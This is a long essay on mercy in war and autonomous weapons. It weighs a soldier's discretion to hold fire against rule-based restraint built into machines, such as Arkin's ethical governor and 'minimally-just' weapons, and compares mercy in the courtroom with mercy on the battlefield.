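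He partly replies to this in his article. He thinks people sometimes learn from war and teach their children and grandchildren about the harm killing does, whereas he sees little reason to expect machines to find new ways of avoiding violence. If fewer people have to decide whether to kill, fewer may discover that a lawful killing was awful, and perhaps nobody will think of raising the standard.

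That could happen, but people can be troubled by what a weapon does without holding it themselves. *Battlefield Mercy* cites the "Highway of Death" in the 1991 Gulf War, when Western forces bombarded retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours, killing 400 of them without losing anyone. Most observers accepted that the attack was legal, yet many found it excessive. They made the judgement Heyns cares about from far away, but too late to help the Iraqis. Such judgements can still improve the rules for the next war, but stopping an attack takes someone involved at the time.

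### Cases that nobody foresaw

The oldest argument for discretion comes from Aristotle, who observed that laws have to be general while the situations they govern vary endlessly. A lawmaker writes for the usual case, so he will get some unusual ones wrong. Aristotle's remedy was equity, which means deciding an unusual case as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

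In *On Mercy*, written for the young emperor Nero, Seneca said that someone showing mercy is free to judge by what is fair and good instead of by a legal formula. Martha Nussbaum develops this idea in her essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993), arguing that someone who pays close attention to the particulars of an offender's life will often find reasons for leniency that a general rule leaves out. People who make a habit of judging particulars well therefore tend to become merciful.

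These writers were mainly concerned with courts and punishment. Adapted to the battlefield, the argument goes as follows:

1. People write the rules on killing in general terms, for situations they can imagine.
2. War produces situations they didn't imagine, including some in which they would not have wanted anyone to use the permission to kill.
3. A person on the spot can sometimes recognise such a situation.
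4. So someone on the spot should be free to hold fire even when the rules allow killing.

*Battlefield Mercy* makes much the same case. It calls the rules on killing combatants "overinclusive" because they expose some people to attack who pose no threat, and it argues that mercy can correct this. In its example, British helicopter pilots in the Gulf War circled over Iraqi tanks to warn the crews, so that they could get out before the pilots destroyed the tanks. One pilot explained that they wanted to be at peace with themselves. The rules let the pilots kill the crews, but their superiority was so complete that they could achieve the purpose of the attack without doing so.

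Scharre describes a more extreme case from his time in Afghanistan, when the Taliban used a six-year-old as a spotter and the soldiers in his unit refused to shoot the child. On the usual reading of the law, anyone who reports soldiers' positions so that others can attack them is taking a direct part in the fighting and becomes a lawful target, whatever their age. The people who developed that rule were presumably thinking of a grown man with a radio. Aristotle's test seems easy to apply here, because it is hard to believe that anyone who helped draft the law would have told the soldiers to shoot.

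But now that everyone in the debate knows about the child, anyone can write a rule for such cases. Zając thinks machines may find child soldiers easier to recognise than other special categories of combatant, since a combatant below a certain height is very probably a child. A weapon with a height rule would have spared Scharre's spotter. The case still shows that a rule which looked complete had a terrible gap, and that the people on the spot noticed it without being warned, but it doesn't show that machines must kill children. An advocate of equity expects other gaps but can't say what they are, because anyone who could describe them could write rules for them.

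In the Strategy Bridge article, Pfaff argues that a person might cope better with considerations nobody anticipated. He compares an autonomous weapon to a machine that passes legal judgments. A human judge can ask whether he would have done the same in the defendant's circumstances, and can discover during the hearing that something nobody had listed beforehand matters. Pfaff thinks this leaves room for mercy. A machine might eventually recognise many relevant facts about a target, but he argues that it would still consider only reasons to harm someone, not reasons to refrain.

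Pfaff nonetheless rejects a ban. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, that adopting a policy counts as acting for a person's sake if it sometimes benefits him and never disadvantages him. Pfaff argues that if machines are more precise than soldiers and don't kill out of rage or fatigue, they put nobody at greater risk, and using them can show respect for the people affected. This may be true of civilians, but it is false of an enemy soldier whom a human would have spared, since the machine makes him worse off. Pfaff's own point about room for mercy implies that such soldiers exist, so his principle can't justify the weapons to everyone they might kill.

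Heyns also compares the use of autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies widely condemn laws that require judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a legislature can't know in advance that no lesser punishment would be enough in a particular case. Heyns thinks people who program autonomous weapons make the same mistake, since they decide to kill on the basis of hypothetical situations. He also cites a 2006 German Constitutional Court decision that struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down.

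Neither comparison fits combatants very well. The state must respect the right to life of the convict and the airline passengers in each individual case, but IHL decides in advance, by category, that combatants may be killed. A judge also has weeks to decide and hears a lawyer on each side, while a rifleman may have two seconds and a poor view. Equity has the most force when someone has time to look, as Scharre's unit and the British pilots did, and very little in a sudden ambush.

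### Judgement and responsibility

Two defences of human decision-making from the autumn of 2026 rely less on mercy. Ramos (2026) begins *We Shot the Wrong People* with his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

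Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But he would keep a person in charge of lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which by reading behaviour and context. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change that.

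His story is an odd argument for human judgement, since a well-trained officer with good information got it badly wrong. It supports giving soldiers better machines at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to soldiers. The judgement Ramos describes is mostly about who is a threat, and machines could in principle become better at that than people. If they did, his point about the child by the road would become a reason to prefer the machine. The argument for mercy doesn't have this weakness, because it applies even if the weapon identifies everyone correctly.

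Ramos also recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Elke Schwarz's September 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, "The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI", discusses responsibility in this sense of answering to other people for what one has done. Schwarz traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. She argues that being responsible means standing in a relation to other people in which everyone affected by an act of force counts as a human being and not as a data point, and she locates moral agency in that relation. She complains that work on "responsible AI" mostly concerns compliance with IHL and other law, when "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". A merciful soldier starts from the same thought, because he has already established that he may lawfully shoot.

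The philosopher Robert Sparrow took a similar position in *Robots and respect* (2016), arguing that respect for an enemy requires a relationship between persons even in war. Zając objects that almost all modern combat lacks such a relationship, and he doesn't see why the victims of aggression should have to form one with their attackers. Pfaff's reading of Sparrow makes the demand more reasonable. Whoever decides to harm an enemy only has to recognise that they are harming a person and consider reasons not to. The two sides needn't communicate, and the target needn't even know that anyone is aiming at him.

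Schwarz's account of responsibility gives people a reason to deliberate seriously somewhere in the process, but it doesn't obviously require anyone to be present for each shot. An artillery officer can deliberate seriously, and so can a commander deciding whether to release an autonomous weapon. Heyns partly accepted this. In his 2017 article, he asks for human deliberation at some level of the decision, though not necessarily over every release of force, and he thinks a person who can override a weapon may be enough if that person really has time to do so. Leveringhaus requires more, because he thinks what matters is the chance to change one's mind at the end.

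### The freedom to be cruel

The freedom that let Scharre's unit spare a child also lets other soldiers shoot prisoners. A defender of discretion can't point to the good cases and dismiss the bad ones as abuse, because soldiers have the same power in both. And if the good cases are what matter, it seems we should value mercy itself and welcome any method that produces more of it with less cruelty.

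One reply is that only a free agent can do the right thing for the right reason. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) concedes that some soldiers are openly racist and that very few think about the moral worth of the enemy when they fire, but argues that a soldier might act for good reasons, whereas a robot acts for none. That is true at least of simple machines, but it is unclear why the man in the stream should care whether the weapon that spares him has good reasons. Zając separates the worth of an action from the credit it earns the person who does it. He imagines a soldier who fights lawfully in a good cause but has no moral feelings, and thinks we should want him to keep fighting but feel differently about it. Likewise, a pure motive makes an act of mercy more admirable, but the enemy can survive without it.

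A better reply uses Heyns's two thresholds to separate the freedom to hold fire from the freedom to fire. The person at the second threshold can only prevent killings that the law would permit. He has no authority to approve unlawful ones. If he hates the enemy and never spares anyone, the enemy is no worse off than if they faced a machine that attacks every lawful target. A freedom confined to the second threshold therefore allows mercy without adding any permission to be cruel.

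A soldier with a rifle is free both to spare lawful targets and to kill people whom the law protects. A weapon could preserve the freedom to be merciful while preventing those unlawful killings, the cruelty that worries the sceptics most. It would refuse to fire at anyone it identified as a civilian or as *hors de combat*, and would fire at a lawful target only if a person looking at that target agreed. That person could spare anyone but could not use the weapon for a massacre, provided that it identified people correctly and nobody tampered with it. It would be slower than a fully autonomous weapon, and people would sometimes die because of the delay. The person could also choose to spare only people who looked like him, so the problem of unequal mercy would remain.

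The best reason to value this freedom, and not just its good use, is that we want the good use but can't specify it in advance. Hospitals let doctors depart from standard treatments for a similar reason. They want patients to recover, but they know that the standard treatment will be wrong for some patients and can't list them all beforehand. If we knew every case in which a soldier ought to hold fire, we could order him to do so in those cases, and he would have little need for the freedom. Since we don't, we need someone who can recognise the cases as they come up.

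This answer gives up some of what defenders of discretion want, because it values the freedom mainly as a means, whereas Leveringhaus sees a loss whenever a machine replaces human agency. But even traditions that prize freedom highly often tie its value to how people use it. In ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* (2026), Craig Hesketh calls the machines as "merciless" as the people who build them and quotes Pope Benedict XVI's warning that every generation has to win freedom again so that it serves love and justice. On that view, a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy is a chance to do good, and it would be worth very little in an army whose soldiers never spared anyone.

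## The case for restraint written into machines as rules

Defenders of discretion want a person to decide whether to fire because nobody can list in advance every case in which a soldier ought to hold fire. Advocates of rule-based restraint can accept an incomplete list because they think it would still save a lot of people. The reasons soldiers give for sparing an enemy tend to recur: he was unarmed, he was running away, he was a child, his side had already lost. If these are good reasons, programmers could write them as conditions, and every weapon could apply them to every target, including men whom soldiers would have hated too much to spare.

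### Arkin's ethical governor

The first design of this kind was meant to enforce the law and a force's own orders, not to show mercy. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say that people generally credit the first working system for ethical reasoning by a machine to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It is a separate piece of software between the part of the weapon that decides to attack and the part that fires, and it works in this order:

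1. The weapon's control system proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy. The governor steps in only if the action is lethal.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from IHL and the rules of engagement. A single violation stops the attack.
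4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it stops the attack.
5. If the attack has passed both checks, the governor searches for the weapon, aim and release point most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. If every option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it stops the attack.
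6. It permits whatever survives these checks. If it has suppressed the attack, it reports which rule was responsible.

The fourth step matters most for mercy. A soldier may kill any lawful target unless something forbids it, whereas the governor lets a weapon attack only those lawful targets that a rule requires it to attack. An army that wanted to spare men washing in streams could leave them off the list of targets the weapon must engage, without writing a special rule to protect them. But if an army ordered its weapons to engage every enemy combatant, the fourth step would spare none of them.

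Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Many people would want to spare soldiers who are burying a friend, but this rule would not have protected the same mourners in an open field. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that left both buildings intact, though the people in the taxi might have died.

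Dennis and Fisher note that these case studies took accurate identification of targets for granted and supplied the relevant information as part of the scenario. The tests therefore show that software can apply rules to a correct description of a scene, but not that a weapon can produce that description, which is a large part of the problem. Arkin did not claim otherwise. In the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* reproduces, he called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

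### Weapons that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin attempted too much. They call his design "maximally-just" because the governor has to assess everything that might make an attack permissible, including proportionality. They propose "minimally-just" weapons, which would have a short, hard-coded list of things not to attack: protected symbols and sites, people signalling surrender, and people who are *hors de combat*. Human planners would still choose the target, but if a missile on its way to a warehouse detected a red cross on the roof the planners hadn't known about, it would abort the strike.

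They argue that complex moral reasoning gives a machine more chances to make a fatal mistake, particularly when it has to weigh conflicting interests. A system that only cancels attacks takes no action against anyone. They also think armies could build this system with existing technology and so have a moral duty to do it now, whereas they consider the maximal version optional and possibly unethical. They would make the simpler system a recommended standard in the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons, and they would publish its code and training images so that poorer countries could use them.

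The law already protects everyone on their list. Their weapon would therefore give quarter, but it would show no mercy in the narrow sense, and it would still kill the man in the stream. But the mechanism suits mercy quite well. If an army added unarmed men to the list, a mistake in applying that condition might let a dangerous enemy escape, and the army's own soldiers might suffer for it. The mistake would never make the weapon attack anyone its orders would otherwise have left alone.

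### Impartial enforcers

The Canadian philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes a more sweeping argument for rules in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He says the purpose of the rule of law is to have people live by principles that apply impartially and benefit everyone. Humans administer such principles poorly because they are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. We could build robots without these faults, so he concludes that anyone committed to the rule of law should want robots to do as much of this work as possible.

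One objection is that biased people will write the programs. MacIntosh accepts that programmers will be fallible, but argues that, unlike frightened soldiers, they can work at leisure, far from the fighting, while colleagues check the code, overseers look for bias and interest groups give their views. He imagines a country that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would also use the guns to oppress and take revenge on the other side because of past religious conflicts. The country might do better to send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, which could win the war without continuing the cycle of revenge.

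This is a good argument against discriminatory mercy. A sergeant who spares only people who speak his language can't pass that preference on to a weapon whose rules don't mention language. But MacIntosh is mainly concerned with enforcing the law, and the law doesn't require mercy. A weapon that impartially killed every lawful target would be a perfect enforcer in his sense. For weapons to show mercy, somebody would have to decide that they should be more generous than the law, and impartiality doesn't determine how generous they should be.

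MacIntosh does discuss leniency in a courtroom. He imagines a machine that gives lighter sentences to offenders who show more remorse, which a human interviewer has scored from one to ten. This sounds crude, but he thinks we might come to find it good enough, because morality and law leave a lot of latitude. He also suggests that where several readings of the law are defensible, a machine could choose one at random and then find precedents to support it. That may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but on a battlefield a man's life could depend on a random number instead of a soldier's mood, and rules were supposed to remove that sort of arbitrariness.

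He also concedes that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, which is close to Aristotle's worry about applying general laws to unusual cases. In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, the computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović answers that moral judgement is hard to write down simply because people contradict themselves and each other. He says critics who reject machines on this ground demand more of machines than of people. He is right that a rule can be an improvement without matching everybody's judgement. But disagreement doesn't explain every gap between law and moral judgement. The law permitted Scharre's unit to shoot the child spotter, though nobody in the unit seems to have wanted to.

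### No life to protect

Waiting to see whether an enemy will surrender can get a soldier killed, but a robot's owners risk only hardware, so they can require more restraint. Zając thinks machines could use non-lethal force or take risks to capture people more often than soldiers do. He also imagines a kind of warfare that aims to disarm, capture or wound all enemy combatants instead of killing them.

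*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the American Philosophical Association's blog, turns this into an argument about duty. According to just war theory, armies must use non-lethal means when these would achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to their soldiers. That risk usually excuses human troops from the duty, but it would rarely excuse an army using robots. Riesen mentions John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that targets weapons instead of people. It would disarm, rather than kill, a villager who keeps a gun for protection and whom a nervous soldier might mistake for a fighter.

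MacIntosh sees some truth in this but raises an objection in an earlier draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014). He argues that the machines will be very expensive and that an army that loses one may lose lives later because it lacks the machine. If we value a soldier's life at about a million dollars, as he thinks military planners sadly have to, the stakes in losing a robot and losing a soldier won't differ by orders of magnitude. But that depends entirely on the robot's price, since by his own figure losing a $10,000 robot would be a hundred times less serious than losing a soldier. His objection works for large armed aircraft but hardly at all for the cheap machines that might replace a rifleman.

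The type of machine also matters because it limits the alternatives to killing. A ground robot might block a road or guard a prisoner until troops arrive. A small flying bomb can't capture anyone, and it can wait only until its battery runs down. An army that buys only flying bombs has given up most of the restraint that Zając and Riesen promise, even though no pilot is at risk.

The choice of machine also affects Zając's proposal for child soldiers, which would apply stricter rules of engagement only where children are likely to fight and use height as a cue for recognising them. An army would need either weapons that can follow different sets of rules or several models that each follow one set.

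### A rule for holding fire

To see what rule-based restraint would involve, consider a simple rule that an army might add to the law. The weapon holds fire on a lawful target if all four of these conditions are true:

1. He has no weapon in his hand.
2. No civilians or friendly troops are within his reach.
3. He is not moving towards a weapon or a radio.
4. Someone can capture him or contain him where he is.

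The man washing in the stream passes easily, whatever his ethnicity or rank, if a ground robot is nearby to contain him. Three other cases are harder. The first is a beaten column fleeing across a bridge with its rifles, like the one Grant let go. The second is a child spotter watching a patrol with a radio already in hand, where a robot could reach the child. The third is a wounded man crawling towards a radio, perhaps to call a medic and perhaps to call artillery.

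| Condition | Fleeing column | Child spotter | Wounded man |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon in hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| No civilians or friendly troops in reach | Yes | Yes, if "reach" means arm's length | Yes |
| Not moving towards a weapon or radio | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capture or containment possible | Only if troops hold the far bank | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fire | Hold fire | Fire |

The weapon kills the men on the bridge because they are carrying rifles. If you think Grant was right, the rule spares too few. The army could change the first condition to "no weapon raised", but that might also protect a company on its way to attack, provided somebody could contain it. The existing rule also produces an odd result within the column if troops do hold the far bank and the enemy general is riding along unarmed. He meets all four conditions, so the weapon spares him while killing the conscripts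 under his command.

The child survives by accident, because the third condition covers someone moving towards a radio and the child already has one. The same loophole protects a man of thirty directing mortar fire onto the patrol, so here the rule spares too many people. If the drafters closed it by adding "no radio in hand", they would expose the child as well as the man. They would need another rule to separate the two, such as Zając's height cue, which would fail to protect a tall fifteen-year-old and might protect a kneeling man.

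"Reach" is ambiguous too. The child can't touch the patrol but can bring mortar shells down on it. If reach includes that, the second condition fails and the weapon fires. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies three obstacles to following the laws of war: the meanings of words shift, the rules are of different kinds, and applying one rule may require reasoning about the whole situation. Schieman gives the example of a local rule that lets soldiers attack unmarked vehicles. Some of those vehicles may be carrying the wounded, whom the law is meant to protect, but fighters have also often used unmarked vehicles to recover valuable weapons. A soldier can't work out from either rule which kind of vehicle he is looking at.

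If the man's wounds have put him out of the fight and he attempts nothing hostile, he is legally *hors de combat*, and the weapon may not attack him regardless of the four conditions. If he can still fight, he fails the third condition and dies, even if he only wanted a medic. Another wounded man who lies still while calling in artillery through a headset meets all four conditions and lives. A sensible soldier might shoot the radio. A machine could do this too, as Canning's idea suggests, but the rule doesn't cover radios as targets because it was written to decide when to shoot people.

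An advocate of rules can reply that this shows only that four conditions aren't enough. Programmers could add a fifth and a sixth, and once they had found a mistake they could correct it in every weapon the army owns. An experienced soldier who has learned to recognise a child spotter can't pass that skill on to a whole army. MacIntosh adds that people can learn from an attack by studying film of it and interviewing witnesses and relatives. This is a decent answer to Heyns's fear that nobody will discover new reasons for restraint once machines do the shooting. The correction comes too late for whoever died in the attack that exposed the mistake, though a human soldier might have made the same one.

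### An enemy who knows the rule

Fighters will soon work out which behaviour stops the machines from shooting. They might leave their rifles in a ditch whenever they hear a drone and pick them up when it has gone. Galliott and Scholz discuss a similar trick, painting a red cross on an ammunition store. They point out that this is perfidy, a war crime, and that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The weapon they propose would also respond only to protected objects that planners hadn't expected, so planners who already knew about a fake could deal with it beforehand.

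Galliott and Scholz also consider attacks on the software. Researchers made a stop sign look slightly weathered in a way that caused an image classifier to read it as a speed-limit sign every time. Others then showed that the altered sign didn't fool at all a system that first locates the sign in the scene, as a weapon would have to. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that would work at every angle and distance and in every light, though they want more research.

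Their legal reply doesn't apply to mercy. Perfidy means faking a protection that the law grants, such as surrender or medical status. A fighter who puts down his rifle because he has heard that the machines spare unarmed men isn't faking anything, since he really is unarmed, and he may lawfully pick the rifle up again the next day.

But a man without a rifle isn't shooting at anyone. If every enemy soldier within sight of a drone drops his weapon, the army has achieved much of what it wanted without killing them. They could return to the fight afterwards, so the fourth condition requires someone to capture or contain them. An army could also program its weapons to withdraw the protection from anyone they detect rearming. Both precautions make the rule harder to exploit, but the fourth condition also narrows its protection. The rule would not protect a man alone on a hillside with only a drone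 overhead.

The army could instead keep its rule secret, or make the weapons ignore it at random one time in five, which would make the enemy less confident of escaping. But critics complain that nobody can rely on human mercy, and a combatant can't rely on a secret or random rule either. An army that gives the enemy a dependable way to stay alive has to accept some exploitation, because a combatant can plan around any rule he can count on.

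*Digital Escalation Potential*, an article in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, warns that restraint will generally lead to escalation if the enemy interprets it as weakness. This may happen between governments, but it is less obvious that a platoon would become bolder because the enemy's robots take prisoners, since it would know that the robots still shoot anyone holding a rifle.

Children are a more serious problem. Zając predicts that autonomous weapons will end the use of child soldiers by making them militarily useless. But if the weapons spare anyone under a certain height, children become the only fighters who can move safely, which gives ruthless commanders a new reason to recruit them. Zając's proposal therefore works against his prediction unless the machines capture the children instead of just ignoring them. Commanders can exploit human restraint in the same way, as the Taliban did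 when they used a six-year-old as a spotter.

### Policy or mercy

If mercy means choosing to spare someone, it isn't clear that a weapon which follows the four conditions is merciful, because the people who wrote the rule have already made the choice, and they will never see the man in the stream. Riesen would not regard this as a defect, because he thinks of an autonomous weapon as an extension of human decision-making that carries out judgements people made beforehand. On that view, the programmers and commanders do the sparing, much as a donor who sets up a scholarship helps students he will never meet.

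MacIntosh suggests building something closer to compassion. He would make a machine less disposed to pursue a goal the more likely it is that doing so would stop others from pursuing theirs. Since people suffer when others frustrate their goals, he thinks this could have the same effect as being moved by suffering, without the machine feeling anything. The disposition would need a good deal of adjustment for war, where the whole purpose is to stop the enemy from achieving his goals.

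MacIntosh accepts that feelings are sometimes part of the job. A machine could turn and wash a dying patient, but he thinks proper palliative care also requires loving compassion. If sparing an enemy were like nursing, a rule could provide only a second-best version of it. He thinks killing may be different, because a necessary killing might be better if whoever did it felt nothing.

The person spared keeps his life whether a soldier or a machine holds fire, and often he won't know that he was in anyone's sights. If he finds out, he may feel grateful to a soldier but merely lucky if it was a machine. Some people would value having had an enemy look at them and relent, and a rule can't give them that. But it is hard to believe that many would give up a better chance of survival for it.

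Someone whom no human will spare might prefer to be killed by a machine. MacIntosh imagines a victim pleading with a human killer who could take pity on him but won't. MacIntosh thinks this refusal adds to the horror, while death by machine would be more like dying in a natural disaster, with no one there to look at the victim with contempt. He admits that the opposite might be true in other cases. Heyns would say that a man facing a machine has lost his hope of a reprieve, but if the machine followed a published rule, he might have a better hope, since he would know that throwing away his rifle could save him.

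The difference between policy and mercy matters more when the policy changes. A general who wants his soldiers to stop showing mercy has to persuade or threaten thousands of people, and some will still hold fire, but he can change his machines' behavior with a software update. In Arkin's design, the constraints that represent the law sit in a long-term store that nobody can change without two-key permission, while the rules of engagement sit in a short-term store for the current mission. A rule of mercy would naturally go into the short-term store, but commanders could then remove it just before a battle where they expected it to be inconvenient, so an army that was serious about the rule would keep it in the long-term store with the law.

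### A floor and a stop

A mixed design can combine rules with human discretion. The rules set a minimum level of restraint, and a person watching the weapon may stop an attack but may not order one that the rules forbid. Galliott and Scholz describe a weapon that refuses certain orders, and the mixed design adds a person who can spare people the rules have missed.

Suppose the rules spare 25 out of 100 lawful targets and the person watching stops the weapon from attacking another five, so 30 men survive. If that person is too tired or full of hatred to stop any attacks, 25 still survive. If the rules would have let the weapon kill the wounded man crawling towards the radio, a person who notices that he is waving for a medic can save him.

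A stop button would probably not satisfy Owuamanam (2026), who objects in *The machines must not choose who dies* to machines that select and attack targets based on sensor data, because a weapon with a stop button still does that. The rule could instead require a person to approve every attack. The two versions differ mainly when the person is absent, overloaded or cut off, because only the weapon with a stop button would then still attack.

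MacIntosh has two objections to letting people call weapons back. The first is that a commander who expected to feel pity, and decided to attack anyway, shouldn't change his mind when he feels it. This is a fair point, but MacIntosh agrees that new facts can justify stopping, and the person watching may learn something the commander didn't know at launch, such as that the target looks about twelve years old. The second is that a weapon that can be recalled has to stay in radio contact, so the enemy might hack it and use it for evil. The mixed design limits this danger if the link carries only the command to stop, because a hacker could then call off attacks but couldn't start any. The enemy could still jam the link. If the weapon holds fire when it loses contact, the enemy will jam it constantly, and if it doesn't, the enemy can remove the human safeguard at any time by jamming it.

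The person also needs enough time and information to use the stop. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a statement from the European think tank cep, Anselm Küsters, an author of the underlying study, says the crucial factor is whether human control works under operational conditions. He warns that otherwise it quickly turns into dependence on the machine. Someone supervising forty weapons with three seconds for each target will approve nearly everything. One remedy is to restrict where the weapons go. Arandjelović quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri's proposal that a conscientious commander should deploy the weapons only where they can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. He finds this unnecessarily limiting, but it would leave the supervisor with fewer doubtful cases.

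The floor also has a drawback. The wounded man with the headset meets all four conditions, so under the mixed design nobody can order the weapon to attack him, even if his artillery is killing the soldiers who are watching him on a screen. They could still attack him with their rifles if they were close enough, because the design restricts only the machine. An army could let a senior officer override the floor in an emergency, and Arkin's design does provide for operator overrides. But an officer who wants revenge could use the same override as one who wants to save his men, so it would bring back much of the discretion that the floor was meant to remove.

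## Whether unequal mercy wrongs those who are not spared

A weapon whose rules ignore ethnicity can't play favourites as the sergeant at the checkpoint does. That is a point in favour of machines only if a soldier does something wrong when he kills one lawful target after letting a similar man go. The usual defence of the soldier is short:

1. IHL allowed him to kill both men.
2. Neither man had a right to mercy.
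3. So he violated no right of the man he killed.
4. Letting the other man go did the dead man no harm, since he would be just as dead if the soldier had shot them both.
5. So the dead man has no complaint about the other man's good luck.

Sceptics about mercy can hardly reject the second step, because Zając's own case depends on it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain why the permission to kill might hold in morality as well as law. They model volunteer soldiers as giving up their right not to be targeted by their opponents. Both sides gain, because each side's soldiers may then target the other's to protect their own people. A soldier who keeps to the rules therefore doesn't wrong the opponent he kills, though he would if he killed wantonly or caused needless suffering.

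The first four steps seem right. The last one assumes that people can complain only about losing something they had a right to, or about ending up worse off. But people also complain about the reason someone treated them differently. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this longest in the context of criminal punishment, where judges and heads of state can show leniency and do so unevenly.

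### Mercy in the courtroom

The medieval theologian Anselm wondered how anyone could be both just and merciful. Markosian explains in *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (2013) that justice seemed to Anselm to mean giving people what they deserve, and mercy to mean treating them less harshly than that. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy gave a secular version of the puzzle in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which he wrote with Jean Hampton. He argued that if mercy tempers justice, it may require injustice, which is a vice. Hampton was more sympathetic to mercy, and compared a merciful God to a parent who punishes a child less harshly out of love, not because justice requires it.

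Mercy also seems to be optional. Claudia Card pointed out in 1972 that it is hard to see an act as mercy if the person had to do it. But if judges may show mercy but don't have to, two offenders who have done the same thing can receive different sentences without either judge making a mistake. Ross Harrison objected that like cases should be treated alike. He thought private people could be as capricious as they liked with their own generosity, because they bear the risk themselves, whereas a state has to justify decisions that affect its citizens' interests.

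The American legal scholar Dan Markel pressed the point hardest, in *Against Mercy* (2004). According to Hessick's *Equality and Justice* (2026), Markel argued that if a judge has a reason for leniency tied to the crime, such as the offender being less to blame than most, then justice requires leniency for everyone in the same position. Without such a reason, he argued, the judge is favouring one person over another who is entitled to the same liberties. In a later manuscript, Markel divided the decisions he objected to into discriminatory ones, based on factors such as race; arbitrary ones, based on factors such as the defendant's name; and random ones, based on methods such as a coin toss.

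Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, replies that mercy has reasons of its own, which come from charity towards the offender. He gives four:

- The offender had a terrible upbringing.
- He committed the crime under unusually severe pressure.
- He is already suffering some grave misfortune, such as a fatal illness.
- He has sincerely repented and reformed.

None of these reasons necessarily reduces the punishment he deserves, but each can make it cruel to impose the full sentence. Because such reasons recur, a merciful judge can apply them consistently. Tasioulas thinks the judge usually has a duty to apply them when they outweigh the case for the full sentence.

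That still leaves cases where the reasons on each side don't settle the matter. An offender may know that a more compassionate judge in the next courtroom would have given him a much lighter sentence. Tasioulas first responds, as in the fourth step of the soldier's defence, that the offender is no worse off than he would have been in a system that never showed mercy, and that he had a chance of a lighter sentence. But Tasioulas doesn't think this fully answers the offender's complaint, because something as important as his sentence has depended on the personality of whichever judge tried his case, and this may express a lack of respect for him. Tasioulas would consider legal rules to guide judges in such cases, though he notes that these might force some judges to act against their deepest moral convictions. He also suggests that offenders have a right to present a case for mercy, even if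 they have no right to mercy itself.

Hessick thinks Markel gave equal treatment too much weight. She argues, much as Aristotle did, that general rules ignore some of the differences between offenders and so punish some people more than they deserve and others less. She also denies that discretion lets judges decide on any ground they like. American appeals courts overturn sentences that a judge has increased because of a defendant's race or nationality, even where the law gave the judge a wide choice. Even a defendant who had no right to the lighter sentence had a right not to be denied it because of his race.

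### What carries over to war

Soldiers don't attack a lawful target to punish him. He may have done nothing worse than report for duty, and he doesn't deserve to die for that, so a soldier who lets him go isn't giving him less than he deserves. Murphy's objection therefore doesn't apply. In *Mercy*, an early draft of a paper on pardons, Perry uses a victorious soldier who spares a beaten enemy as a standard example of mercy, and agrees with Markosian that this can be mercy even if the enemy didn't deserve death.

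The better comparison is with a creditor who may collect a debt but doesn't have to. Tasioulas sets this model aside for criminal courts, because a judge has a duty to punish, but it fits a soldier fairly well. It doesn't fit perfectly. A creditor gives away his own money, while a soldier who spares an enemy may be putting his comrades at risk, and he is acting for a state. Harrison's reason for letting private people be capricious therefore doesn't apply to him. (Tasioulas doubts that it works for private people either, since he sees no value in a departure from justice that has no reason behind it.)

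Some of Tasioulas's reasons for mercy have counterparts in war. A conscript whose government would shoot him for deserting is under severe pressure, and a man who has just watched his brother die is already suffering. Repentance has no obvious counterpart, because a soldier who has fought lawfully may have nothing to repent of. Still, the reasons that do carry over show that mercy in war can respond to facts about the enemy, and that soldiers could respond to those facts more or less consistently.

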